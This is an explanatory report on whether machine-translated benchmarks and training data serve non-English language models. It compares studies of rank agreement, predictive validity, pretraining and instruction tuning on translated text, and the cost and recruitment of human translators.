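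tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Identical rankings have a tau of 1, reversed rankings have −1, and unrelated rankings have about 0. The team used a version that also adjusts for ties. In the six languages, tau was between .91 and .94. The 29 models form 406 pairs, so a tau of .91 means that about 388 pairs were in the same order in both rankings and 18 were not.

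The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Singh and colleagues' fourteen models form 91 pairs, and the total movement of 7.3 places corresponds to about four to seven reversed pairs. Their result is therefore equivalent to a tau of roughly .84 to .92, although they compared the sensitive questions with the whole sample rather than with the neutral questions. Most of the moves they counted were of one place.

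The choice of models probably explains some of the remaining difference. Thellmann and colleagues tested models ranging from 0.36 billion to 123 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and almost any test will rank a very large model above a tiny one. Singh and colleagues tested no model with fewer than 7 billion parameters, so more of their models were close in size. When a buyer is choosing between two similar models, the share of sensitive questions could still determine which one ranks higher.

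Agreement between two parts of MMLU is no evidence, however, that MMLU agrees with a Swedish exam. Testing that requires native benchmarks.

### Whether a translated score predicts a native one

In the main part of their study, Thellmann and colleagues ranked the 29 models on six native benchmarks, one of which covers two languages, and compared each ranking with the one from DeepL's translation of MMLU in the same language. The table shows how well the two rankings agreed in each of the seven pairings. GPT-5.2 estimated the share of culturally sensitive questions. On 500 questions also labelled by three annotators, it agreed with the majority 90.6% of the time, and most of its mistakes were neutral questions that it labelled sensitive.

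| Native test | Content | Questions | Culturally sensitive | Tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skolprov (Swedish) | University entrance and professional licensing exams | 545 | 14% | .89 |
| Exam-ET (Estonian) | Official school exams | 1,614 | 45% | .88 |
| INCLUDE (Lithuanian) | Local exams | 534 | 69% | .87 |
| NRK-Quiz (Norwegian) | Quizzes from the public broadcaster | 3,600 | 86% | .85 |
| DanishCitizenTest | Citizenship and residence exams | 668 | 95% | .82 |
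| INCLUDE (Estonian) | Local exams | 224 | 17% | .72 |
| SwedishFacts | People and events in Sweden | 1,292 | 98% | .51 |

About 384 of the 406 pairs of models were in the same order on Skolprov as on translated MMLU. On SwedishFacts, about 307 pairs were in the same order and roughly a hundred were reversed. The SwedishFacts figures are rough, since the 95% interval for tau runs from .25 to .74.

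Even with a tau of .89, the best model on one test may not be the best on the other. The same five models scored highest on Skolprov and Swedish MMLU, but only one was in the top three on both. A buyer could use the translated test to shortlist models, but not to choose among the shortlisted ones.

High agreement is also weaker evidence than it seems, because strong models do well on almost everything. Thellmann and colleagues therefore examined what they call proxy validity, which is how well a score on a translated benchmark predicts the score on a native one, beyond what general model strength predicts.

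They answered it by fitting two regression formulas to the scores. A baseline formula predicts a model's native score from its size and its reading score in the same language. An extended formula adds its score on translated MMLU:

baseline: native score = *c* + *b*₁ × log(size) + *b*₂ × reading

extended: native score = *c* + *b*₁ × log(size) + *b*₂ × reading + *b*₃ × translated MMLU

The regression estimates *c* and the *b*s separately for each formula. If the extended formula fits much better, the translated test provides information about native performance that size and reading ability don't. The reading score comes from Belebele, which is also a translated benchmark, so the baseline already benefits from one translated test.

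*R*², the measure of fit, is the share of the variation in the models' native scores that a formula explains. For Skolprov, adding translated MMLU to size and reading raises *R*² from 85.6% to 98.4%, which explains almost nine-tenths of the 14.4% that size and reading had left unexplained.

Because 29 models are few for a regression, the team checked whether each result depended on the particular models it had chosen. It repeated the calculation 5,000 times with models drawn at random from the 29, and then left out each of the 17 model families in turn. A result counted as robust if it met three conditions:

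- Adding MMLU significantly improved the fit.
- The 95% interval for *b*₃ excluded zero.
- *b*₃ stayed positive and significant whichever family was missing.

A result was marginal if the improvement was significant but another condition failed. It was null if the improvement was not significant and the interval for *b*₃ included zero.

| Native test | Explained by size and reading | Explained with translated MMLU added | Share of the remainder that MMLU explains | Result |
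|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skolprov | 85.6% | 98.4% | 89% | Robust |
| INCLUDE (Lithuanian) | 89.0% | 96.5% | 69% | Robust |
| NRK-Quiz | 93.4% | 97.5% | 62% | Robust |
| Exam-ET | 95.4% | 97.9% | 53% | Robust |
| INCLUDE (Estonian) | 81.8% | 87.7% | 32% | Marginal |
| DanishCitizenTest | 95.1% | 96.0% | 18% | Marginal |
| SwedishFacts | 35.3% | 38.8% | 5% | Null |

The Danish result lost significance when the team left out the Cohere, Llama or Qwen models, and the Estonian INCLUDE result lost it without the Qwen models. The Estonian test may be too short. With 224 questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of 3.3 points, and scores on other tests can't predict that random error.

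Thellmann and colleagues think the overlap in subject matter between the native test and MMLU matters most. Of Skolprov's 545 questions, 340 come from licensing exams for doctors, dentists and other health professions, and 125 from a mathematics and physics exam. MMLU covers all these fields. The share of culturally sensitive questions is a poorer guide, since 86% of NRK-Quiz's questions are sensitive and it still gave a robust result. Their explanation fits the data, but it rests on only seven pairings.

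Scores on translated MMLU predicted the results of Swedish medical exams despite errors in the translations. Four of the five MMLU translations came from EU20, where at least two of three language models had marked an error in 34% of MMLU items. Those errors may have lowered the scores.

The translated score might also predict native scores only because it reflects how well a model does on MMLU in English. When the team added English MMLU scores to both formulas, translated MMLU still significantly improved the predictions for the six pairings other than SwedishFacts. The evidence for SwedishFacts became mixed, because the improvement was still not significant (*p* = .092) but the interval for *b*₃ now lay just above zero. These results all come from DeepL translations into five European languages, and the pattern could be different in Yoruba or Telugu.

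### Local facts or written answers

SwedishFacts differs from the other native tests in two ways. Nearly all its questions are about Sweden, and it is the only test in which models have to write an answer instead of choosing one. A model might recognise a Swedish politician's name in a list of four but fail to recall it without the list. Either difference could explain why scores on translated MMLU, a multiple-choice test, predict SwedishFacts scores so badly.

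Thellmann and colleagues see some support for the first explanation in the Danish citizenship test, which is multiple-choice and almost entirely local in content. Translated MMLU added little there too. But they acknowledge that their study can't separate the two explanations. Doing so would require a multiple-choice test of Swedish facts, or a test with written answers and little local content.

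An earlier study used the same format for local and translated questions. For *MultiLoKo*, Hupkes and Bogoychev (2025) commissioned 500 questions in each of 31 languages, all with short written answers. They started from the most visited Wikipedia pages in each language and discarded topics that are well known worldwide. Native speakers wrote questions about the remaining passages, other speakers reviewed them, and two more people answered each question to check the answer key. Translators then put the 500 English questions into the other 30 languages. A model's Swedish can therefore be tested with questions about Swedish topics or with translated questions about topics from the English-speaking world.

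Eleven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answered half of the questions. The best model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, averaged only 34.4% on the local questions. The models ranked in the same order on local and translated questions by average score across all the languages, and no model's average differed by more than 3.3 points between the two sets.

Scores in individual languages differed much more. GPT-4o scored up to 22 points lower on local questions than on translated ones in some languages, and up to 14 points higher in others. The paper defines the direction of this difference in two opposite ways, and these figures follow the only one compatible with the unchanged ranking. The order of the languages from easiest to hardest also changed, with rank correlations between .45 and .88 depending on the model. A developer who used the translated questions to decide which languages needed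 more training data could easily choose the wrong ones.

Hupkes and Bogoychev conclude that translated questions may be good enough for comparing models on average, but not for measuring ability in a particular language. Using Google Translate instead of human translators lowered every model's average score, by up to 5.8 points, but only three pairs of neighbouring models swapped places in the ranking.

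In MultiLoKo, local and translated questions ranked models identically when both required written answers, which gives some reason to suspect that the format contributed to the poor result for SwedishFacts. But that ranking averages over 30 languages, so gains and losses can cancel out, and translation might still have changed the ranking on Swedish alone. The models' scores also ranged from 2.5% to 34.4%, so most pairs were easy to put in order.

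### Which tests agree with users

Tests written in the language are also imperfect measures of what people want from a model. *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares the rankings of 30 models on several tests with their rankings on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. The table shows some of the Spearman rank correlations, which use the same scale as tau but give different values for the same data.

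| Test | Chinese | French | German | Spanish | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MGSM (translated) | .86 | .81 | .85 | .80 | .71 |
| ARC (translated) | .82 | .74 | .77 | .80 | .80 |
| CMMLU (native) | .68 | | | | |
| Global MMLU (translated) | .49 | .42 | .40 | .35 | .33 |
| Older machine-translated MMLU | .47 | .40 | .37 | .35 | .30 |
| XNLI (translated) | .23 | .24 | .41 | .48 | .59 |

CMMLU consists of questions from Chinese exams, and its ranking of models was closer to users' preferences than the rankings from either translation of MMLU. Wu and colleagues infer that translating English benchmarks is not enough, and other researchers often cite this result as evidence for native tests. But the result comes from one native test in one language, and the paper gives no margin of error. With 30 models, the 95% interval for CMMLU's correlation of .68 runs from roughly .43 to .84, which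 includes the lower correlations for both translations. The same models took all the tests, so the difference may be more certain than that range suggests.

A test's subject seems to matter more than whether the test is translated. In Chinese, the translated versions of ARC and MGSM both correlated better with users' judgments than CMMLU, which was written in Chinese. Professional translators produced the Chinese part of Global MMLU, but its correlation was only .01 higher than that of the machine-translated version.

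A later comparison found no advantage for a native test. Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026), in *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, tested three open models, each in one version that reasons at length before answering and one that doesn't. Scores on INCLUDE, the collection of local exams, correlated at −.26 with user ratings on the same website, now called LMArena, and at .83 with scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder English version of MMLU.

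Six models are far too few to distinguish −.26 from zero. The team also classified one model's errors on INCLUDE by hand, and most were errors of fact. In Bengali and Chinese, over 96% came from gaps in knowledge rather than from misunderstanding the question. A native exam can therefore be mainly a test of knowledge, as MMLU is. But when Wu and colleagues sampled 10,000 requests in each of six languages, they found that 30% to 45% were for help with writing, which multiple-choice exams don't test.

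### Why native tests do not replace translated ones

Only translated tests give every language the same questions. Skorobogat and colleagues point out that INCLUDE may test German with questions from a driving exam and French with questions on other subjects.

Using the same procedure to write questions in each language does not make them equally hard. Tagalog had the second-highest average score of MultiLoKo's 31 languages, ahead of languages with far more text on the internet. Hupkes and Bogoychev suspect that the Tagalog question writers wrote easier questions.

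Native tests also tend to be smaller. Thellmann and colleagues compared the 224 Estonian questions in INCLUDE with 2,800 translated ones. Near a score of 50%, the standard error is 3.3 points on the native test and 0.9 on the translated one, so only the translated test could reliably distinguish two models 4 points apart. But if the buyer cares about Estonian history, the translated test may not measure the right knowledge.

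Machine translation is also cheaper, though it is unclear by how much. Wu and colleagues estimate that the benchmarks in their survey cost more than $11 million, but they assumed 10 cents per question.

Many teams write tests directly in the language. Wu and colleagues found 2,024 papers from 2021 to 2024 with multilingual benchmarks, and 61.4% of them did not use translation. But many of these benchmarks are for older tasks, such as classifying texts. According to Hupkes and Bogoychev, virtually all the benchmarks that developers often use to test language models in many languages are translations from English.

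Translating native tests into English can also help show whether a low score comes from hard questions or from a model's weakness in the language. Hupkes and Bogoychev had people translate local questions into English to check this. The Bengali set ranked 26th easiest when all the sets were in their original languages, but fourth easiest when they were in English, so the models' Bengali was probably the problem. The Russian set moved the other way, from seventh easiest to 21st.

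The comparison is imperfect because models may have learned some local facts only from text in the local language. Gemini 2.0 Flash, for example, scored 6.1 points higher on average when local questions were in the local language than in English. The method is also expensive. MultiLoKo needed 15,500 original questions, 15,000 human translations into English and 15,000 from English.

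## Experiments that train models on translated text

Translated text shapes models as well as tests. Developers build a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of a very large body of text, which developers measure in tokens (words or parts of words). In instruction tuning, it learns from a much smaller set of requests paired with good answers. Translated text enters these stages in three ways:

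- Developers translate English web text for pretraining.
- They translate English instructions and answers for tuning.
- They collect web pages for pretraining without knowing that software translated many of them.

### Machine-translated web pages

*A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated* (Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known measurement of translated web text. It uses 6.4 billion sentences in 90 languages, taken from crawls from December 2017 to February 2020, that all have at least one translation elsewhere on the web. It groups the sentences that translate each other, and 57.1% of them belong to groups spanning three or more languages. This percentage leaves out sentences without a translation, which made up 90.6% of the English sentences in the crawls. In the ten languages with the least text, a translated sentence typically existed in more than eight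 languages, compared with four in the ten languages with the most text.

The more languages a sentence appeared in, the worse its translations scored on quality estimation, so Thompson and colleagues infer that software produced most of these translations. They estimated quality only for translations between English, German, French, Japanese and Chinese, so the inference is less direct for small languages. The original text was often poor too. When the team looked up 100 of the most widely translated English opinion and conversational sentences, most came from articles with little substance, on subjects such as tips for new boat owners, probably written to earn advertising money.

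In *MameLoshnLM*, Katz, Goldman and colleagues (2026) later audited the about 144,000 pages labelled as Yiddish in mC4, a collection of web text in 101 languages that developers often use for pretraining. Only 42.2% came from known Yiddish sources. At least 29.8% appeared to be machine translations, and another 21.9% were in Hebrew, which has the same alphabet.

The translated pages also used proportionally fewer words from Hebrew and Aramaic, many of which are common in everyday Yiddish. These made up 10.2% of the words on the genuine pages and 3.6% on the translated ones. When Llama 3.1 8B translated English versions of Yiddish texts back into Yiddish, only 1.6% of its content words came from Hebrew or Aramaic, compared with 6.2% in the Yiddish written by native speakers. After the team trained Llama further on 915 million words of native Yiddish, mostly from scanned books, the share in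 its translations rose to 4.7%.

Llama's Yiddish may be thinned-out because the model was trained on machine-translated pages, or because its training data included too little Yiddish of any kind. Neither team trained a model on the translated pages to measure their effect.

### Pretraining on deliberately translated text

Experiments with deliberate translation provide more direct evidence. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Language Model Pretraining using Machine-translated Data*, translated about 100 billion tokens of English educational web text into nine languages. They translated one sentence at a time with a small version of the translation model NLLB, to see whether even rough translations would be useful. They then trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on 1.5 trillion tokens of the translations and the English originals.

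The model compared best with others in the languages with the least text. It averaged 44.4% in Swahili and 38.7% in Welsh, ahead of every other model in the comparison, including the larger Gemma 2.6B (40.2% and 32.3%). In French, Gemma led by 49.8% to 46.1%. However, these models differed in much more than translation, and most of the tests, such as ARC, HellaSwag and XNLI, were translated or adapted from English.

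Velasco and Roque (2025), in *Scaling, Simplification, and Adaptation*, ran a more controlled experiment on a much smaller scale. They trained models of 124 to 774 million parameters in Indonesian and Tamil. They trained some only on native text (4.3 billion tokens in Indonesian and 5 billion in Tamil), some only on text translated from English (2.9 and 4.8 billion), and others on the translated text followed by a smaller amount of native text (1 and 2.5 billion).

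The table shows results for the largest models on tests that Velasco and Roque classify as native. The scores are balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on each label. The inference test has the same task as XNLI.

| Test | No pretraining | Native text | Translated text | Translated, then native |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesian sentiment | 56.0% | 63.7% | 62.6% | 63.7% |
| Indonesian inference | 37.1% | 56.6% | 61.6% | 61.4% |
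| Indonesian toxic language | 41.0% | 54.7% | 45.2% | 48.3% |
| Tamil sentiment | 75.8% | 86.2% | 90.6% | 92.1% |
| Tamil inference | 40.0% | 43.4% | 43.6% | 45.6% |

Translated text was better than no pretraining on all five tests, and on most of them it was about as good as native text or better. The Tamil results are striking because the translations were so rough. The software scored only 4.6 on BLEU for Tamil, compared with 38.7 for Indonesian. The clear exception was toxic language, where the models without native pretraining were almost ten points behind. Insults depend on local usage, which a translated English web page can't supply.

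Models pretrained on translated text were also weaker at grammar. On a test of picking the grammatical sentence from a pair, the largest Indonesian model scored 57.4% after native pretraining and 49.7% after translated pretraining, which is no better than guessing. In Tamil, further pretraining on native text raised the translated-text model's score from 62.8% to 72.8%, slightly above the native-only model's 70.9%.

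Two features of the experiment favour translation. All the models learned the tasks in the table from machine-translated examples, which may have helped those already trained on translated text. The Tamil model trained on both native and translated text also had more data, with 7.3 billion tokens compared with 5 billion for the native-only model. But the comparison is still close to the choice facing a team that has run out of native Tamil, because it can't add more.

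Velasco and Roque also had a language model simplify the English before translation. This should have reduced translation errors, but the resulting models generally predicted native text less well. Variety in the original English seems to have mattered more than ease of translation.

### When the training data and the test share artefacts

A model trained on translated text can score well on a translated test because the two have the same peculiarities. For example, a model trained on a billion words of DeepL's Finnish will have seen the verb DeepL uses for the hunting chameleon in the Finnish ARC, so it may choose the right answer more often without being any better at Finnish. The training text and the test can also share subject matter, since a translated web page and a translated exam question may both be about American high schools. The same problem appeared on XNLI, where the gains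 from training on back-translated text disappeared on pairs written in Spanish.

The largest pretraining experiment had opposite results on different tests. For *MultiSynt/MT*, Idahl, Tiedemann and colleagues (2026) translated 155 million English web documents into 36 languages. They trained models with 2.15 billion parameters, each on 100 billion tokens of either these translations or native web text. On standard tests, many of them translated, in Danish, Dutch, Italian, Portuguese and Swedish, the model trained on translations needed only about 28 billion tokens to match the native model's final score, and its own final score was about 15% higher in relative terms.

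For Norwegian, the team also used tests that people had created in the language. Pretraining on native text gave higher scores throughout training on idiom completion and on quizzes from the national broadcaster, NRK, and a higher average across the whole Norwegian test suite. But pretraining on translated text gave higher scores in the later stages of training on Norwegian adaptations of two English tests, CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA.

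The earlier comparison of 29 models also used NRK's quizzes, and translated MMLU ranked the models in much the same order as the quizzes did. A translated test can therefore rank a varied group of models well and still lead developers to choose the wrong training data for Norwegian users. The 29 models differed greatly in size and general ability, whereas Idahl and colleagues' models differed only in their training data.

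Shared artefacts could explain the 15% gain, but so could better source material. The English documents came from a collection that keeps only high-quality pages, while the native web text had gone through different filters. Idahl and colleagues acknowledge that this difference in quality could account for the whole gain. They also trained each model only once, so they can't say how much the results vary between runs.

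Multiple-choice tests also missed differences in fluency. In Swedish, models trained on the output of three translation systems scored almost the same, although people had rated the systems' translations very differently. A language model that judged the models' free-form text ranked them in the same order as people had ranked the translation systems, and rated none of them less fluent than a model trained on native text. Human readers, however, preferred the writing of models trained on native text more often in five of six languages, though they made only 482 comparisons, half of them in Swedish.

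### Native and translated instructions

Instruction tuning uses far less text than pretraining, so translation may do less harm there. Some researchers think tuning mostly teaches a model the form of a good answer. But translation can introduce errors that are specific to instructions. *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) gives the example of a request to translate a sentence into English, which became a request to translate it into Basque in the Basque version. The Basque instructions were nevertheless generally good in a manual check of a small sample.

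Chen, Yu and colleagues (2024) compared native and translated instructions in *Is It Good Data for Multilingual Instruction Tuning*. For the native sets, they used 3,854 Spanish, 3,944 Chinese and 423 Russian examples that volunteers had written for Aya, an international project. For the translated sets, they translated equal numbers of Aya's English examples with Google Translate and with Command R, a language model. They tuned eight models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on each set, one language at a time.

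The table shows scores for two of the models, averaged over the two translated versions. TyDi QA and XQuAD test question answering, and the XQuAD scores count only answers that match the answer key exactly.

| Test | Origin | Gemma 7B, native data | Gemma 7B, translated data | Qwen 1.5 7B, native data | Qwen 1.5 7B, translated data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMMLU | Written in Chinese | 48.7 | 47.4 | 72.3 | 68.0 |
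| TyDi QA | Written in Russian | 33.6 | 32.6 | 37.0 | 30.7 |
| XQuAD | Human translation | 17.4 | 14.7 | 34.9 | 23.5 |
| MGSM | Human translation | 32.5 | 35.2 | 40.9 | 39.5 |
| MMLU | ChatGPT translation | 52.5 | 53.8 | 50.2 | 49.7 |

Testing only on translated benchmarks can miss losses caused by training on translated instructions. Gemma scored worse with translated instructions on the tests written in Chinese and Russian, but slightly better with them on translated MMLU and MGSM. For Qwen, the choice of instructions made little difference on the translated tests, but translated instructions lowered its scores by 4.3 points on CMMLU and 6.3 points on TyDi QA.

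XQuAD doesn't fit this division, because it is a translated test and still shows a large advantage for native instructions. Chen and colleagues think that tests in which a model writes its answer reveal differences that structured tests hide. Their results on open-ended questions only partly support this. With GPT-4-Turbo as judge, models trained on native instructions gave much better answers to translated questions, but no better answers to questions that people had originally written in the language. Different people wrote Aya's native and English examples, so differences in answer length or style could also explain some of the gaps.

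To separate the effect of bad translation from that of foreign content, the team translated the native Chinese instructions into English and back, which kept their Chinese subject matter. On CMMLU, every model shown scored higher when trained on these than on instructions translated once from English, whichever translator was used. Qwen 1.5 7B, for example, scored 72.3 with the native instructions, 70.5 with Google's round-trip translations and 67.6 with Google's translations from English. Translation therefore lowered the score by 1.8 points, and the change of content lowered it by another 2.9. With Command R as the translator, translation accounted for 3.4 points and content for 0.5, but content accounted for the larger part in seven of the eight comparisons across four models. Results on the Russian test were mixed.

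The gaps also depended on how strongly the tuning changed the model. When the team cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, to a hundredth of its normal value, Qwen scored about 72 on CMMLU with either native or translated instructions. A lower rate protects a model from poor examples, but the model also learns less from good ones. With native instructions, the larger Qwen 14B scored 36.5 on XQuAD at the normal rate and 33.4 at the lower one.

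### Translated summaries and translated documents

Wang, Meng and colleagues (2022) found in *Understanding Translationese in Cross-Lingual Summarization* that translated text can harm or help the training of summarisation models, depending on where it appears in the data. They first trained mBART-50 to summarise English documents in Chinese, Russian, Arabic and Czech. One copy of the model learned from human translations of the summaries, and the other from Google's translations of the same summaries.

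The automatic score, ROUGE, counts the words that a model's summary shares with a reference summary. In Chinese, the copy trained on machine-translated data scored higher than the other copy (42.7 to 40.2) when the references were also machine translations, but lower (38.7 to 39.1) when they were human translations. The same reversal occurred in the other three languages.

Five graduate students rated 100 Chinese summaries on a three-point scale without knowing where they came from. They gave the copy trained on human-translated data an average overall score of 2.16 and the other copy 1.77. A developer who had only machine-translated references would have picked the lower-rated copy.

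The team then reversed the arrangement, training the model to produce summaries originally written in English by people from translated documents. Machine-translated documents alone were again worse for training than human-translated ones, but adding them to the human-translated ones helped when a tag marked each machine-translated document. The ROUGE score rose from 32.9 to 33.9 for Arabic, from 32.9 to 33.8 for Russian and from 34.8 to 35.8 for French.

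The benefit was much larger when human translations were scarce. With only a tenth of the human-translated Arabic documents, the model scored 26.9, and adding all the machine-translated ones raised this to 31.8. The machine translations probably helped because the model only had to understand the awkward Arabic. A model learns to write like the text it is trained to produce, which here was original English.

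### Low-resource languages have the most errors and the most to gain

Bad translations are most common in low-resource languages, which depend most on translated data. In *Translation Errors Significantly Impact Low-Resource Languages in Cross-Lingual Learning*, Agrawal, Fazili and Jyothi (2024) compared a model's scores on XNLI's professionally translated test questions with its scores on new machine translations that had been turned back into English. The model scored higher on the machine versions by 10.9 points in Swahili and 10.8 in Urdu, but by only 2.9 in French and 2.0 in Spanish. The study examined test data, but the same faults would also do damage in training data.

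Machine translations are more literal and therefore easier to turn back into English, which could inflate these gaps. But native speakers also found real faults in the human translations. In one Urdu example, a "pretty scary day" had become a beautiful day. When speakers relabelled 200 examples in each language, they agreed with the original label 90.5% of the time in English, but only 66.5% in Hindi and 60% in Urdu. On machine translations, agreement was 80% in Hindi and 71% in Urdu. About four in ten examples in a model's training data would therefore have a label that a speaker disputes if the model were trained on the human-translated Urdu.

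Agrawal and colleagues trained the model on back-translated English, which raised its scores in every language but still left a gap of 10.5 points in Swahili and 9.2 in Urdu. A model can't be trained to give the expected answer to a question whose meaning has changed in translation unless it also learns the translation errors.

Yet Swahili was also one of the languages that gained most from machine-translated pretraining. The two findings are compatible because a model can learn a lot of vocabulary and general knowledge from rough text when little other text is available, while a single wrong word can ruin a test question or a labelled example.

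Small amounts of human translation can also help. For *SMOL* (Caswell, Nielsen and colleagues, 2025), professionals translated 863 English sentences and up to 584 short documents per language. The sentences and documents together cover 115 low-resource languages. The team chose the sentences to include as many common words as possible. It then used this material and an older word list to train Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, to translate from English.

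They measured the result with chrF, which compares a translation with a reference by the short sequences of characters they share, usually of one to six characters. Like F1, it combines precision *P* and recall *R*, which here are the shares of the translation's and the reference's sequences that also occur in the other text:

chrF = 5*PR* / (4*P* + *R*)

The chrF score, usually multiplied by 100, depends more on recall than on precision. If the reference has *raíces* ("roots") and a system writes *raíz* ("root"), chrF counts the shared *raí*, whereas BLEU counts only whole words, which don't match here. chrF is therefore more suitable than BLEU for languages whose words have many endings.

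Training raised the average score from 35.6 to 39.4 in the languages with translated sentences and from 36.9 to 41.0 in those with translated documents. The model had trailed the larger Gemini 2.0 Pro before training and was slightly ahead of it afterwards. The gain was only 1.9 points in 38 better-served languages that existing translation systems also covered, and Google Translate remained ahead there. Putting ten well-chosen examples in the prompt achieved about half the improvement without training. Caswell and colleagues did not train a model on machine translations of the same texts, so the gains don't measure how much better human translation is.

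Their first attempt trained the model in both directions, into and out of English, and it got worse at translating every language pair. Each English text had translations in up to 115 languages, so when the model translated into English, it had to produce the same sentence up to 115 times in one pass through the data. It memorised those sentences instead of learning to translate. The team solved the problem by training only from English, where the repeated text was the input and each output was different. Anyone who reuses a test or dataset that exists in many languages can run into the same problem, even if every translation is perfect.

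### Filtering and mixing

Developers can try to keep the benefits of translated text by discarding the worst of it. *Aligning Large Language Models to Low-Resource Languages through LLM-Based Selective Translation* (2025) reports that a filter removed about half of a set of Hindi tuning data, and describes filtering as effective and as making training more efficient. It also recommends mixing the translations with the original English. If removing half of the data doesn't make the model worse, filtering may prevent much of the harm from bad translations.

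Filters for translated text mostly catch errors, not unnatural style. In the mBART experiment, software translated each machine-translated summary back into English and discarded the summary if too little of the original wording remained. The students still preferred the model trained on human translations.

Filtering web pages is harder because a developer doesn't know which ones are translations. *Human vs Machine Translation Detection* (2026) tested detectors in English, Spanish, Swahili and Afrikaans. Classifiers trained for the task were accurate on legislative text from translation systems covered in their training, but missed far more machine translations from new systems or on new subjects, such as medicine. General language models rarely flagged fluent machine translations. Thompson and colleagues suggest looking instead at how many languages a sentence appears in. Idahl and colleagues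 label their translated corpus as synthetic, but warn that copies may end up in later web crawls and be used to train the next generation of translation systems.

Many developers now mix translated and native text. *BYOL* (2026), a recipe for adding low-resource languages to existing models, combines cleaned-up native web pages, translations of English educational text and some of the original English. *Wolof-Adapted Industry-Ready Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) describes Wolof instruction data that combines native material with Google translations, which native speakers assessed. The developers treat the translations as an imperfect but useful supplement to native text.

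How much native text a team can find depends on where it looks. Removing everything doubtful from the Yiddish part of mC4 would leave about 60,000 pages. Katz and colleagues got 723 million words from the scanned collection of the Yiddish Book Center, an archive in the United States, far more than the whole Yiddish part of mC4. Languages without a large printed literature don't have that option, and teams working on them may have very little text to train on if they don't use translations.

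## Recruiting and paying translators

Teams that hire people to translate a benchmark have to find suitable speakers, agree on pay and arrange for someone to check the translations. Some of the most detailed records of this work come from projects in African languages, where qualified translators can be hard to find and wages differ widely between countries.

*Beyond Counting Datasets* (Yu, Asai and colleagues, 2022) examined 156 public datasets that cover at least one language besides English, 33 of which involved translation. By their estimates, languages with more crowd workers and more researchers who know the language had more datasets. Wealth could explain both the number of available workers and researchers and the number of datasets, so the correlation doesn't prove that recruiting more speakers would lead to more datasets.

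### Four ways to find translators

A team that hires through a freelance platform can choose each translator itself. In *Bridging the Gap*, Alhanai, Kasumovic and colleagues (2024) hired freelancers on Upwork to translate 3,674 Winogrande questions into Amharic, Bambara, Igbo, Sepedi, Sesotho, Setswana, Shona and Tsonga. They ranked candidates by self-reported knowledge of both languages, Upwork badges and success rates, past earnings, and experience translating into the target language. None of these measures translation quality directly, and a client who gives a Tsonga translator a good rating may not read Tsonga.

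Translation companies, also called language service providers, find and hire translators for the buyer. Alhanai and colleagues used a company called Translated for three of MMLU's medical subjects, which need specialist knowledge. The company guaranteed that its translators had experience in both translation and the subject. The buyer doesn't have to recruit translators, but also doesn't choose them and may not know what they earn. Companies can also deliver poor work, as the one that translated ARC into Finnish did at first.

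A third option is to recruit through a research community. For *Uhura*, Bayes, Azime and colleagues (2024) needed ARC and TruthfulQA questions translated into six African languages. They found professional translators through Masakhane, a grassroots collective of researchers who work on African languages, and a coordinator for each language supervised the translators and reviewed their work. For *IrokoBench*, Adelani and colleagues asked the coordinators to recruit the translators too, and a logistics company in Kenya managed recruitment and payments.

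A coordinator who speaks the language can judge candidates far better than a foreign buyer. But the project then depends on one person's contacts and judgment, and a coordinator may find it awkward to reject the work of someone they recruited. In very small projects, the coordinator can also be a translator, as Etori and colleagues' only coordinator for Giriama was.

Volunteers are the cheapest option, but a project can't control how much they translate. Global MMLU set a minimum of 50 human-translated questions for its volunteers' languages, which is less than half a percent of the test.

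### Shortages, dialects and subject knowledge

When Alhanai and colleagues searched Upwork for translators, they got fewer than 100 results each for Bambara, Sepedi, Sesotho, Setswana, Shona, Tsonga and Xhosa. Fewer still would have been qualified, available and willing to accept the pay. For some languages, the team could not find anyone with experience and hired people without it.

The shortage also made it harder to keep translating and checking separate. The team hired 28 people to correct translations. Nine had already worked for it as translators, but none of the nine corrected their own work.

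*Building Better* (Ousidhoum, Beloucif and Mohammad, 2024) reports that crowdsourcing sites such as Amazon Mechanical Turk and Prolific have the same problem, and that some researchers respond by hiring people from roughly the right region who don't speak the variety needed. For example, many projects have treated North African Arabic as a single dialect.

Alhanai and colleagues' translators also spoke different dialects, and the team had too few candidates to control this. Each translator translated between a fifth and all of the questions in a language, so a test could change dialect partway through. A model's score might then vary between parts of the test because of the dialect rather than the questions.

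Translating a text for several regional variants of a language costs more. The University of Michigan's *Appendix A (Estimating Translation Costs)*, a guide for people who run international surveys, says such a text needs more translators or advisers. It also says that prices rise when translators for a language pair are scarce, and that specialised texts cost more, either because translators charge more for them or because they take longer.

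Translators' lack of subject knowledge is a particular problem for exam questions. African schools teach many of MMLU's subjects only in English or French, so a translator may never have come across the technical terms in their own language. Adelani and colleagues therefore translated only five of the 57 subjects, which they considered culturally neutral and easier to translate, so what the test measures depends partly on how hard each subject was to translate.

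Most of the Ewe, Lingala and Wolof translators were more fluent in French than in English, so the project first had professionals translate the MMLU questions into French. The Ewe, Lingala and Wolof translators then worked from that version. This made better use of the available translators, but any mistake in the French could pass into three more languages.

Bayes and colleagues let translators skip or flag questions they could not translate well. This is probably better than forcing a bad translation, but it leaves each language with a slightly different test. The TruthfulQA test set has 809 questions in Yoruba and 778 in Zulu.

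### What 2.37 cents a word pays

Alhanai and colleagues paid their Upwork translators $0.0237 a word. They describe this as a minimum of $8.75 an hour, and compare it with an average wage in South Africa of $7.30. Whether a translator really earned $8.75 depends on speed:

hourly pay = rate per word × words translated per hour

At $0.0237 a word, a translator had to translate about 369 words an hour to earn $8.75 an hour, and about 308 to earn the South African average. The table also gives these speeds in minutes per question, based on an average question length of about 20 English words.

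| Words an hour | Time per question | Hourly pay |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 6.0 minutes | $4.74 |
| 308 | 3.9 minutes | $7.30 |
| 369 | 3.3 minutes | $8.75 |
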